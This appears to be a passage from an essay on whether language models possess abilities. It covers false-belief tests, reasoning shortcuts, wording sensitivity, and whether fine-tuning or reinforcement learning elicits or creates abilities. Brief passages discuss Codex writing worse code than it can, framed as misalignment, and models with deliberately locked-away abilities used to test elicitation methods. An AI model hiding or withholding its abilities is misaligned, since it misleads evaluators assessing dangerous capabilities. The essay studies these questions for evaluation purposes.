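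More training doesn't always remove such an obstacle. Park and colleagues trained a network on photographs of faces, and after two million steps it still couldn't draw women wearing hats from an ordinary description, but it could when they altered its internal signals. They hypothesize that generative models in general go through a phase in which they have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, but nearly all their evidence comes from simple pictures.

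### A test that misleads in both directions

Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand that someone can be wrong. In one, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. Children are asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. In a study from the early 1980s, none of the three- to four-year-olds chose the blue cupboard, but 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

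Language models began to pass such tests a few years ago, but in 2023 and 2024 critics showed that small changes to the stories made the models fail. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models more systematically, on 192 versions of the stories. Because a base model may not answer a question in the form a tester wants, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two locations as the next word.

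In half of their stories the character sees the object move, so the right answer is the new location. The last sentence also came in two forms, such as "John thinks the wine is in the" and "John goes to get the wine from the". These are the shares of correct answers for three OLMo 2 base models, with the number of weights in billions:

| Model | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
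|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13B | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32B | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

A tester who used only false beliefs and the word "thinks" would have given the 13B model 94%, which is better than the 83% that adults scored on the false-belief questions. But after "thinks", the model also chose the old location in 81% of the stories where the character had watched the move, so it was mostly responding to the word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to write "Alex thinks" when Alex may well be wrong, and the model has learned to associate the word with a contrast to the facts.

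The "goes to get" stories are better evidence that the 13B model has some ability, even though its false-belief score there is close to chance. It chose the old location in 54% of the stories where the character had missed the move and in only 10% of those where the character had seen it, a difference of 44 points, compared with 13 points after "thinks". So the model's answers depend on what the character saw, but the wording that produces its best false-belief score largely hides this.

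The pattern also depends on how researchers run the test. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested, including the 13B OLMo 2, did best when the character knew as much as the reader.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found components in a Qwen model that detect when a representation no longer matches the world, whether it is a belief or a photograph. This mechanism is more general than the test requires, and Millière and Rathkopf ask for generality in a competence. That counts against calling it a shortcut just because it isn't specifically about minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms just for beliefs.

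### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed that a high score may reflect a shortcut. They tested models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", but the models usually labeled it as implied because every important word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The shortcut produced high scores on the standard tests of the time because, when two sentences shared words in this way, the second nearly always did follow from the first.

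Later models use subtler shortcuts. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. Presumably it was relying partly on what people tend to write. Reasoning models do much better at such tasks, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. In another study from that year, models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly but did very badly once a route included an unlikely detour. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' predictions, it was full of streets that couldn't exist.

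Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a shortcut in their task by accident. The task describes people standing in a line. The model gets a list of names and a set of statements in random order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and has to determine whether one person is in front of another. An early version of the program that wrote the problems listed the names in the order of the line, so the list alone revealed the answer. A small Qwen model trained on these problems scored at least 99%, even with 2,048 people in the line. After Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, it scored 62% on one wording and 66% on another, on average about four points more than before training. A larger Qwen model without special training also used the clue. It scored 90.5% with the names in order and 77.3% with them shuffled.

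### One question in two wordings

Jiang and Zhai argue that we should credit a model with a competence only if it succeeds on a whole family of problems that one rule can solve. The model must correctly answer problems of every size in the family, in every equivalent wording. A finite test can show that a model fails this condition, but not that it always meets it.

To reword a problem, they turned some of the statements around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffled the names and statements. For each pair of wordings, let R be the share of problems where both answers are right, D the share where both are wrong, and U the share where exactly one is right. Then

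$$R+D+U=1,\qquad \text{average accuracy}=R+\tfrac{U}{2}$$

The second equation shows how an average can hide the relevant failures. A model that gets both wordings right on half the problems and both wrong on the other half has an average accuracy of 50%. A model that always gets exactly one wording right has the same average but never meets the condition.

GPT-4.1 got both wordings right in 97.0% of the pairs when the line had 4 people, but in only 56.8% when it had 1,024. In the 1,024-person pairs, it got exactly one wording right 32.7% of the time and both wrong 10.5% of the time, so its average accuracy was still 73.1%. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of the pairs.

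On the longest problems, success on one wording is a weak predictor of success on the other. GPT-4.1 got 77.5% right in the original wording and 68.5% in the new one. If the two results were independent, it would get both versions right about 53% of the time (0.775 × 0.685), which is close to the actual 56.8%.

Random sampling explains part of this, but wording also has a large effect. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when Jiang and Zhai sent an identical prompt twice, but only 80.2% of the time when they turned every statement around. Shuffling the statements made little difference. With the statements in their original form, changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered the model's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9%, partly because it tended to answer "yes".

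GPT-4.1 is an old model, but newer ones are still sensitive to wording. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine frontier models moral dilemmas and found that paraphrasing a dilemma changed how often a model chose an option by up to 99 percentage points. Either choice was defensible in those dilemmas, so these shifts aren't failures of ability.

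Each question in the line-up problems is about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one statement. If Amy is one of the two and her statement puts her in front of someone, she must be at the front. A model can therefore answer without working out the rest of the order, so a right answer doesn't show that it followed a chain of a thousand steps. This also makes it harder to say why models fail, because a model that can reason in steps may still have failed to find the one useful sentence among a thousand.

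We can learn more by giving a model room to work. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before it answers:

| Effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
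| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

With up to 1,024 people, high reasoning effort fixed almost every failure in both wordings, so GPT-5.4's mistakes without reasoning were mostly due to a lack of computation. At 2,048 people, high effort raised accuracy on the original wording to 94.0%, but accuracy on the new wording was 65.0%, slightly lower than with no reasoning. The model finished every answer, so it hadn't run out of space.

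In the shorter problems, all the turned-around statements came from one end of the line, but in the problems with 2,048 people they were scattered at random along it. The model may have failed because the line was longer, because the two phrasings alternated unpredictably, or for both reasons, so Jiang and Zhai decline to attribute the failure to length alone. Someone could separate the causes by scattering the turned-around statements in a line of 1,024 people and testing high effort again. OpenAI had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, and they may do better.

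Two other models in the study failed for reasons that had little to do with the order of people in a line. Gemma-4-31B often began to explain its reasoning instead of answering "yes" or "no" as instructed, and it reached the 20-token limit before giving an answer. When it did answer problems with up to 128 people, it was right at least 93% of the time on all the ordinary relations tested. Qwen3.5-27B, which could use up to 24,000 tokens for reasoning, was right nearly 100% of the time when it finished. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowers this to 87.0% for the original wording and 79.1% for the other. The unfinished problems may have been harder, so we can't assume that it would have got them right too.

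Jiang and Zhai's condition is too strict as a requirement for competence in Chomsky's sense. A person who understands "in front of" would still make mistakes with a thousand shuffled sentences, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't know what the words mean. The condition is better suited to deciding how far we can rely on a model. A model that fails it may lack the ability or may have it but be blocked from using it, and the results with more reasoning effort help to settle which.

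### When to accept an excuse

If reasoning effort, answer formats and competing circuits can all hide an ability, a determined defender of the claim that a model has the ability can explain away any failure by saying that something got in the way. Critics reasonably complain that no result could then count against the claim.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare a language model to a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Her failures make it less likely that she understands arithmetic, because cheating or memorised questions would explain the whole record better. In general, they argue, a failure shows that an ability is missing only if there is no equally good explanation on which the ability is present. This is right, but it needs a standard for good explanations. A claim that something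 blocked an ability should meet three requirements.

The evidence for an obstacle should include more than the failure it is supposed to explain. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the individual letters. Anyone can check the split by running the tokenizer. Unlike "the model was confused", this explanation also predicts that the model will have trouble with other tasks that depend on spelling and will do better when spaces separate the letters.

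Removing the obstacle should also let the model succeed across the whole family of problems, including those it already got right. High reasoning effort did this for GPT-5.4 up to 1,024 people. The bias that comes with the word "thinks" explains failure less well. Kouwenhoven and colleagues identified an internal signal in a 7B OLMo 2 model that corresponds to the word and subtracted it while the model read the stories. The model then did better on true beliefs after "thinks" and worse on false ones. The signal was clearly influencing its answers, but if the bias had been the only obstacle to fully understanding the stories, the model should have done well on both kinds of belief without it.

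Finally, the help must not supply the answer, as a prompt that tells a model to write "57" does. This can be hard to judge. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity from the parent's name. If the prompt states the relationship, the same models can easily reverse it. This shows that they understand the parent relationship works in both directions, but not that they could recall the celebrity's name from their weights, because the prompt contains the name.

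One way to check is to give the same help to a system that we have good reason to think lacks the ability. Park and colleagues did this in effect by trying their interventions on earlier copies of the network. If the interventions had worked on those copies too, the interventions rather than the network would have been doing the task. The trick questions about the chair and the coat fail this kind of check, because small models that couldn't solve the problem still passed when they only had to choose between two answers.

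An excuse that doesn't meet these requirements may still be true, but we should stop relying on it. The longer people search for an obstacle without finding one, the more likely it is that the ability is missing.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how the requirements apply when both sides have a reasonable case. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, ABC becomes ABE, and the task is to say what MNO becomes. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins Q, T, B, K, A, M, the same rule turns QTB into QTA and TBK into TBM. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked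 a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. On this view, the models could reason by analogy, but poor counting made them fail the puzzles.

Other researchers had already found that language models were poor at counting, which is independent evidence of the obstacle. But that doesn't prove that poor counting caused these failures. If it did, errors should become more common as the rule moves letters further along, and they should disappear for rules that involve no positions, such as reversing the letters. If a model couldn't reverse TBK just because the alphabet was unfamiliar, poor counting wouldn't explain the failure.

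Webb and colleagues also presented evidence that models could solve the shuffled puzzles when they had help with counting. To meet the second requirement, this help has to work for many shuffled alphabets and rules. The help doesn't supply the answer if the model writes the program, because the model still has to identify that the last letter moved two places, and the interpreter only does the counting. If a tester writes a program that already contains the rule, solving the puzzle doesn't show that the model can find the rule.

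Even if the excuse meets all three requirements, the two sides may mean different things by "reasoning by analogy". Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know whether models could apply a familiar relation in an unfamiliar setting, and keeping track of a new order is arguably part of that. Millière and Rathkopf, who are sympathetic to Webb's reply, point out that people also have to keep track of the order, though they can look back at the printed alphabet. They suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts. The ordinary alphabet is so common in training data that a model may be able to give the letter two places after C without counting. If so, counting played no role in its successes, and by their test it is an extra demand.

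But the same fact supports Lewis and Mitchell. If the model succeeded because it had memorized the alphabet, its success was not evidence that it could handle an order it had just learned. We could say at most that such a model can find the rule in an example and apply it to a familiar sequence, but needs help with counting to apply it to a new one.

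## Does training reveal an ability or create one?

A Python interpreter can help a model count without changing the model's weights, but training always changes them. Engineers trained model A with reinforcement learning to produce model B, which answers 85% of bare multiplication questions correctly, compared with 2% for A. If a model succeeds only after such a change, did it have the ability before?

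People who test models for dangerous abilities need to know whether training reveals an ability or creates one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, while teaching it a new one takes more information. Before training, a model with a hidden ability may get the same score as a model without it.

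### Aristotle's three levels

In *De Anima* II.5, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can be a knower. Every human being is a knower in the first sense, because humans can learn. Someone who has learnt grammar is a knower in the second sense, because they can use that knowledge whenever they wish, if nothing outside them prevents it. Someone who is using it right now, to recognise a particular letter A, is a knower in the fullest sense. Aristotle adds that "can be a general" means something different when we say it of a boy than when we say it of a grown man.

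The tennis player without a court is at the second level. A network with random weights is at the first level for anything it is large enough to learn, much as a newborn baby "can" speak Finnish.

Aristotle treats learning as a real alteration in a person, and thinks that going from having knowledge to using it is either not an alteration or one of a different kind. This seems to fit language models well, since training changes a model's weights and running it on a prompt doesn't. One might conclude that a base model already has whatever abilities a prompt can bring out, which is Aristotle's second level, and has only the potential to acquire the rest, which is his first.

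If a base model can answer questions once it has seen a few solved examples, it is reasonable to say that it already knew how to answer them, at least if the prompt doesn't supply the answer. But needing to change a model's weights doesn't show that it lacked the ability. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people who are asleep, mad or drunk have their knowledge in one sense and lack it in another. Waking a sleeping grammarian changes something in him, but it doesn't teach him grammar. Similarly, a change to a model's weights might only let it use an ability that earlier training put there.

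### A mask, a fink or a new object

The philosophy of dispositions offers three comparisons for what training does. Training might remove a mask, like taking the packing out of a fragile glass. It might act as a fink, like a device that switches on the current when someone touches a dead wire. Or it might make something new, like a glassblower who melts down a thick tumbler and blows a thin wine glass, whose fragility wasn't hidden in the tumbler.

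The dead wire would conduct if someone touched it, because the fink would make it live, but it isn't live now. Similarly, it may be true that a model would multiply if engineers trained it for a week and then tested it, even though it can't multiply today. If success after training were enough to show a hidden ability, a network with random weights could already do everything that training would teach it.

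The same kind of training can create an ability and then unmask it. Park and colleagues trained their image network on the same pictures throughout. Up to about step 6,000, the training was still creating the ability to draw small blue circles. In some runs, further training then got the network to draw them from ordinary descriptions. So we can't tell from the type of training whether it is creating an ability or unmasking one.

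We can sometimes tell by giving the same training to a network that never had the ability. If training only reveals an ability, that network should gain much less. OpenAI's engineers came close to running this comparison when they built Codex, an early model for writing programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reports that a GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none of 164 programming problems in one attempt each. After training on 100 billion tokens, mostly of Python code, it solved 28.8%. The engineers were surprised to find that starting from GPT's weights made training faster but gave no better results than starting from scratch. Codex therefore seems to have got the ability from the code rather than from GPT's earlier training.

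### The definition in the Codex paper

Chen and colleagues also proposed a definition of what a model is capable of, because they wanted to show that Codex sometimes writes worse code than it could. They put three solved problems before each new one, and Codex wrote worse programs when those solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Telling Codex to write correct code anyway helped only a little. To call this misalignment rather than a lack of skill, they had to say in what sense Codex was capable of better.

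They define a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform it. They give two sufficient conditions. The first is that someone can make the model perform the task by prompting it, fine-tuning it on far less data than was used in pre-training, performing surgery on the network, or using another technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The second is that the model is capable of another task that requires doing this one.

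The first condition is circular if its last phrase covers the whole list. Fine-tuning would then show that a model was capable only if it harnessed something latent, and to know that, we would already have to know whether the model was capable. If the phrase covers only the unnamed techniques, the condition is not circular, but it is far too easy to meet. The prompt "Repeat this number: 57" would show that a model can add, and so would surgery that transplanted an adding circuit from a different network. The word "another" supports the circular reading, because it implies that prompting, fine-tuning and surgery are ways of harnessing what is latent.

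The second condition avoids circularity, but it requires us to know what a task involves for a model, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a model can answer Jiang and Zhai's line-up questions from one sentence, although they appear to require a chain of up to a thousand comparisons.

Chen and colleagues note that their definition has problems, but these matter little for their own experiment, which used prompts rather than fine-tuning. They also considered whether buggy examples simply confuse Codex, leaving it unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely to matter much because Codex had seen plenty of bad code in training. However, we can't use the definition to determine whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or created it, because we would already need to know the answer to apply the definition.

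### How cheap is cheap?

Harding and Sharadin avoid the circularity by treating the tuned model as a second model, so its success never counts as a success of the first. They see no difference in kind between tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. But they accept that if tuning succeeds with very little computation compared with the original training, that is indirect evidence that the first model already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

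Comparing later training with the original training can be misleading, because the original training is so large. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied OLMo-2, whose developers have released copies saved throughout its training. One copy had just finished general pre-training on 3,896 billion tokens. Another had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more selective material, an increase of 0.13%. A person reading without a break would need nearly thirty years to get through those 5 billion tokens. The additional training raised the model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 2.5% to 13.5%, and it would be strange to say that so much text couldn't have taught the model anything.

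Donoway and colleagues propose an absolute measure, in bits. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she sends them to Bob one at a time. An answer that the model already expects takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both copies train on it. The excess description length is the total cost of sending the answers, minus what it would cost to send the same number of new answers using the final model:

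$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on answer y<sub>i</sub> under the weights θ<sub>i−1</sub> that the model has just before training on it, and L<sub>test</sub>(θ*) is the average loss on a new answer under the final weights. The difference measures how much useful information the model gained from the examples during training. If the answers are random, the difference is close to zero, because they contain nothing that would help the model answer new questions.

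Suppose a model can apply any of 1,024 ciphers but has no information about which one we want, and each would turn a given message into different text. The first encrypted message takes ten bits to encode, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If the model settles on the right cipher after that, every later message takes none, and the excess description length is ten bits however many examples there are. Those ten bits raise the model's success rate from about 0.1% to 100%. Most people would say the model could already use the cipher and only lacked information about which one we meant.

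But a few bits can also teach something new. A seven-digit telephone number contains about 23 bits, and someone who hears it once may be able to recite it, which she couldn't do before. The telephone number is the answer, while the ten bits about the cipher only select a method for producing the answer. We can tell the difference by asking new questions, because what someone learns from one encrypted message helps with every other message, whereas learning one telephone number doesn't help with any other.

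This is why success on new questions after very little training is good evidence that the model already had the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement that fine-tuning brings. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, while matching 1,000 foreign words to their translations takes about 8,500 bits. So if such a small change made a model translate hundreds of sentences it hadn't trained on, the vocabulary must have been in the model already.

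The argument is weaker for multiplication, because its rules are short and a hundred weights might hold an important part of them, especially in a network that can already add and copy digits. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting and teaching produce different patterns in how much information a model absorbs during training, and that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance. Researchers can check such methods on models in which they have deliberately locked an ability away, since they then know the ability was already there. Part of the information absorbed may still concern only the form of the answer. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a format produces a burst of apparent progress early in training that is unrelated to acquiring the ability.

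### Reinforcement learning and the base model

The largest dispute over whether training reveals or creates abilities concerns reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Their mathematics tests used six sets of problems, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. They also tested models on programming and on problems that involve pictures.

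With one sample per problem, the trained models were better. As the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-weight original was about nine points ahead at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-weight Qwen model through its training on competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 sample | Training problems, 256 samples | New problems, 1 sample | New problems, 256 samples |
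|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't extend its reasoning beyond the base model's limits. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. On school problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, they read the reasoning behind its correct answers and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess would hardly ever pass all the tests.

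Their data contain exceptions. On a set of 500 competition problems, the Qwen model solved 96.2% within 256 samples before training and between 96.4% and 97.4% after training with each of six algorithms. Longer training with one of those algorithms lowered the figure to 95.4%. In a group of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original never solved. A single problem that only one of the models solved proves little, whichever model it was, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

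Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's solutions were improbable under the base model. They used perplexity, a per-token average of how improbable a text is under a model, and found that it was low for these solutions. But an average can hide one crucial step that the base model is very unlikely to write. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 under the base model. Its perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens has a probability of one in a million instead, the base model is 900,000 times less likely to write the solution, yet the perplexity rises only to 1.13. The check also covered only two problems.

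A Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, however, did better than its base model at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues take this to show that training on another model's solutions can add new patterns of reasoning. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning could do the same.

### What a model can reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, think it is a mistake to identify reinforcement learning with creating abilities and imitation with eliciting them, or the reverse. What matters is whether training makes a model more likely to do things already within its reach or extends that reach. They show how far the first can go with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its original distribution p<sub>0</sub>. The best distribution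 under that penalty is

$$q(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where R is the reward for answer y to question x, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a β of 0.178 raises an answer from 2% to 85%. A huge improvement can therefore come entirely from reweighting answers that a model already gives. If the original probability is exactly zero, no β will help.

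Taken literally, though, the formula makes almost everything a matter of reweighting. A β of about 0.0086 would take the random program UNIFORM from 10<sup>−50</sup> to 85%. In practice this could never happen, because training can reward only answers that turn up, and UNIFORM would never produce the right one. Li and Liu therefore define a model's reach by what it can produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. They distinguish answers the model gives readily, rare answers that turn up in enough samples, answers that require a series of unlikely steps, and answers it can't produce at all. Training that makes the rare answers common is elicitation. Completing the unlikely steps usually takes something besides reward, such as search, a tool or feedback on partial solutions, and Li and Liu count this as creation.

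This makes the dividing line depend on how many samples someone can draw, as Li and Liu accept. A student who can draw only a hundred is unlikely to find a solution that turns up once in 10,000 samples, but a large company can find it. The same training would then create an ability by the student's standard and reveal it by the company's.

Li and Liu's distinction helps explain an apparent conflict. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model's reasoning beyond its base model. A curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, so a model may learn something from the easier ones that lets it solve a harder one. By Li and Liu's standard, that would be creating an ability, whereas the training Yue and colleagues studied mostly made rare answers common.

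*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards under greedy decoding. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 samples, and 23.5% of its individual samples were right. The paper attributes most of the benefit of short training to stable formats that bring out what the model could already do, but finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

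### Rewards that carry no information

Mao and colleagues tried to distinguish revealing an ability from teaching one by giving rewards at random, so that the rewards contained no information about which answers were right. If a model improves anyway, it can't have learned the right answers from its rewards.

They took the two copies of OLMo-2, from before and after the additional 5 billion tokens, and trained both on the same written answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each copy. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 percentage points on average and reached 80% in its best run, while the earlier one gained 0.6 points and never finished above 9.5%. Because the training material was identical, the difference in results must come from the models.

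Another experiment replaced every question with random tokens, using a still later copy of the model that started at 20.5%. The best of 32 runs ended at 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but no run rose above 23% when the instruction was random too. Neither the nonsense questions nor the rewards could have taught the model arithmetic, so most of the skill it needed to reach 68.5% must have been there already.

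The best runs can mislead, because picking them out required knowing the right answers. Choosing one run in 32 provides only five bits of information, far too few to teach a model arithmetic, but it makes training with random rewards look much more reliable than it is. The average gain of 4.5 points better reflects what random rewards usually do.

The paper calls what a model can become its reachability, defined as the highest average score that any permitted training procedure would give it within a fixed budget. Two copies of OLMo-2 that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when the rewards depended on correct answers. In Aristotle's terms, both would have failed the grammar test before this training, but one was much closer to being a grammarian. Reachability is useful to know, but it isn't yet an ability, because even a network with random weights has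 high reachability if the budget is large enough.

### The same results under four accounts

Philosophers with different accounts of ability could accept all of Yue and colleagues' measurements and still disagree about what the training did.

On the possibility view, if one success is enough to show an ability, the training created almost no abilities and removed a few. In a set of 30 competition problems, the original 7-billion-weight model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The view therefore implies that the trained model lost the ability to solve four problems, even though it became better at mathematics on any single attempt. If the view instead requires reliable success, the training created many abilities, because the trained model solves nearly every time many problems that the original solved only occasionally.

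A supporter of the conditional view would ask how often the original model was trying. Yue and colleagues gave it no solved examples, and they mention that base models without them often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text. Some of the improvement seen when each model gets one sample per problem may therefore come from the trained model attempting the problems more often, rather than attempting them better. If short training mostly improves format, this may explain a large part of the improvement. To find out, someone would have to classify the original model's failures.

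On the dispositional view, the training changed how the model's success rates were spread across problems, and there is no single moment at which an ability appears. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero. The model became less like model E, which is right some of the time on every problem, and more like model F, which is always right on some problems and always wrong on the rest.

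If competence is an internal mechanism, pass@k can't show whether training revealed an ability or created one. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts may be using the same method as the trained model but usually making a mistake, or it may have used a different method. Valid written reasoning is some evidence that the base model has a method, but it doesn't show that the trained model uses the same one. Higher scores don't show that a model has a general method either. Jiang and Zhai found that reinforcement learning improved models' results on line-up problems left out of training, but the trained models still failed some of the tests.

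### Models A and B

The accounts give these verdicts on the two invented models:

| Account | Can model A multiply? | Can model B? | What did the training do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence as an internal mechanism | Yes, if a general method produces its correct steps | Yes, on the same condition | Revealed the ability if B uses A's method, created it if the method is new |
| Possibility, one success enough | Yes | Yes | Made success more frequent |
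| Possibility, reliable success required | Only if some prompt and sampler make it reliable | Yes, if 85% is reliable enough | Created the ability, unless A could already be made reliable |
| Conditional | Yes, if it usually succeeds when it tries | Yes, if 85% is reliable enough | Revealed the ability if it mainly led to more attempts |
| Dispositional | To some degree with written steps, barely without | To a higher degree with written steps, unknown without | Removed a mask and strengthened the ability |

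Under the tight convention about what counts as a model, B's success never counts as A's, so saying that training "revealed" an ability means only that A already had an ability of the same kind.

Much of the disagreement in the table would disappear if we knew more about A and B. For example, we don't know how A's mistakes are spread across problems when it writes out its steps. Drawing a few hundred answers to each problem would show this. If A succeeds about 40% of the time on every problem, taking the most common of many answers can already make it more accurate than a single answer from B. If A always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the others, at least 45 of B's 85 percentage points come from problems that A never solves. B's ability to solve those would be new on nearly any account.

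We also don't know whether B still uses A's method. Researchers could identify the parts of A's network that produce its correct steps and disable the same parts in B. If B then fails, it probably still uses A's method. Reading A's written steps would show which of A's failures were attempts at multiplication.

Suppose we learn that A has a general method, always uses it, and makes a slip in 60% of its answers, spread evenly over the problems, while B uses the same method and makes a slip in 15%. Someone who thinks having the method is enough will say A could multiply and training reduced its slips. Someone who requires each answer to be reliable will say A couldn't multiply and B can. They would make the same predictions about both models, so they disagree about the word "can". People disagree in the same way about a pianist who has learned a difficult piece but still stumbles in most performances.

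The choice of word can still have consequences. If a law forbids the release of models that can design a toxin, a company and a regulator may agree on every measurement but disagree about whether the law applies. The law would have to specify what success rate a model must reach, within how many attempts, and after how much further training.
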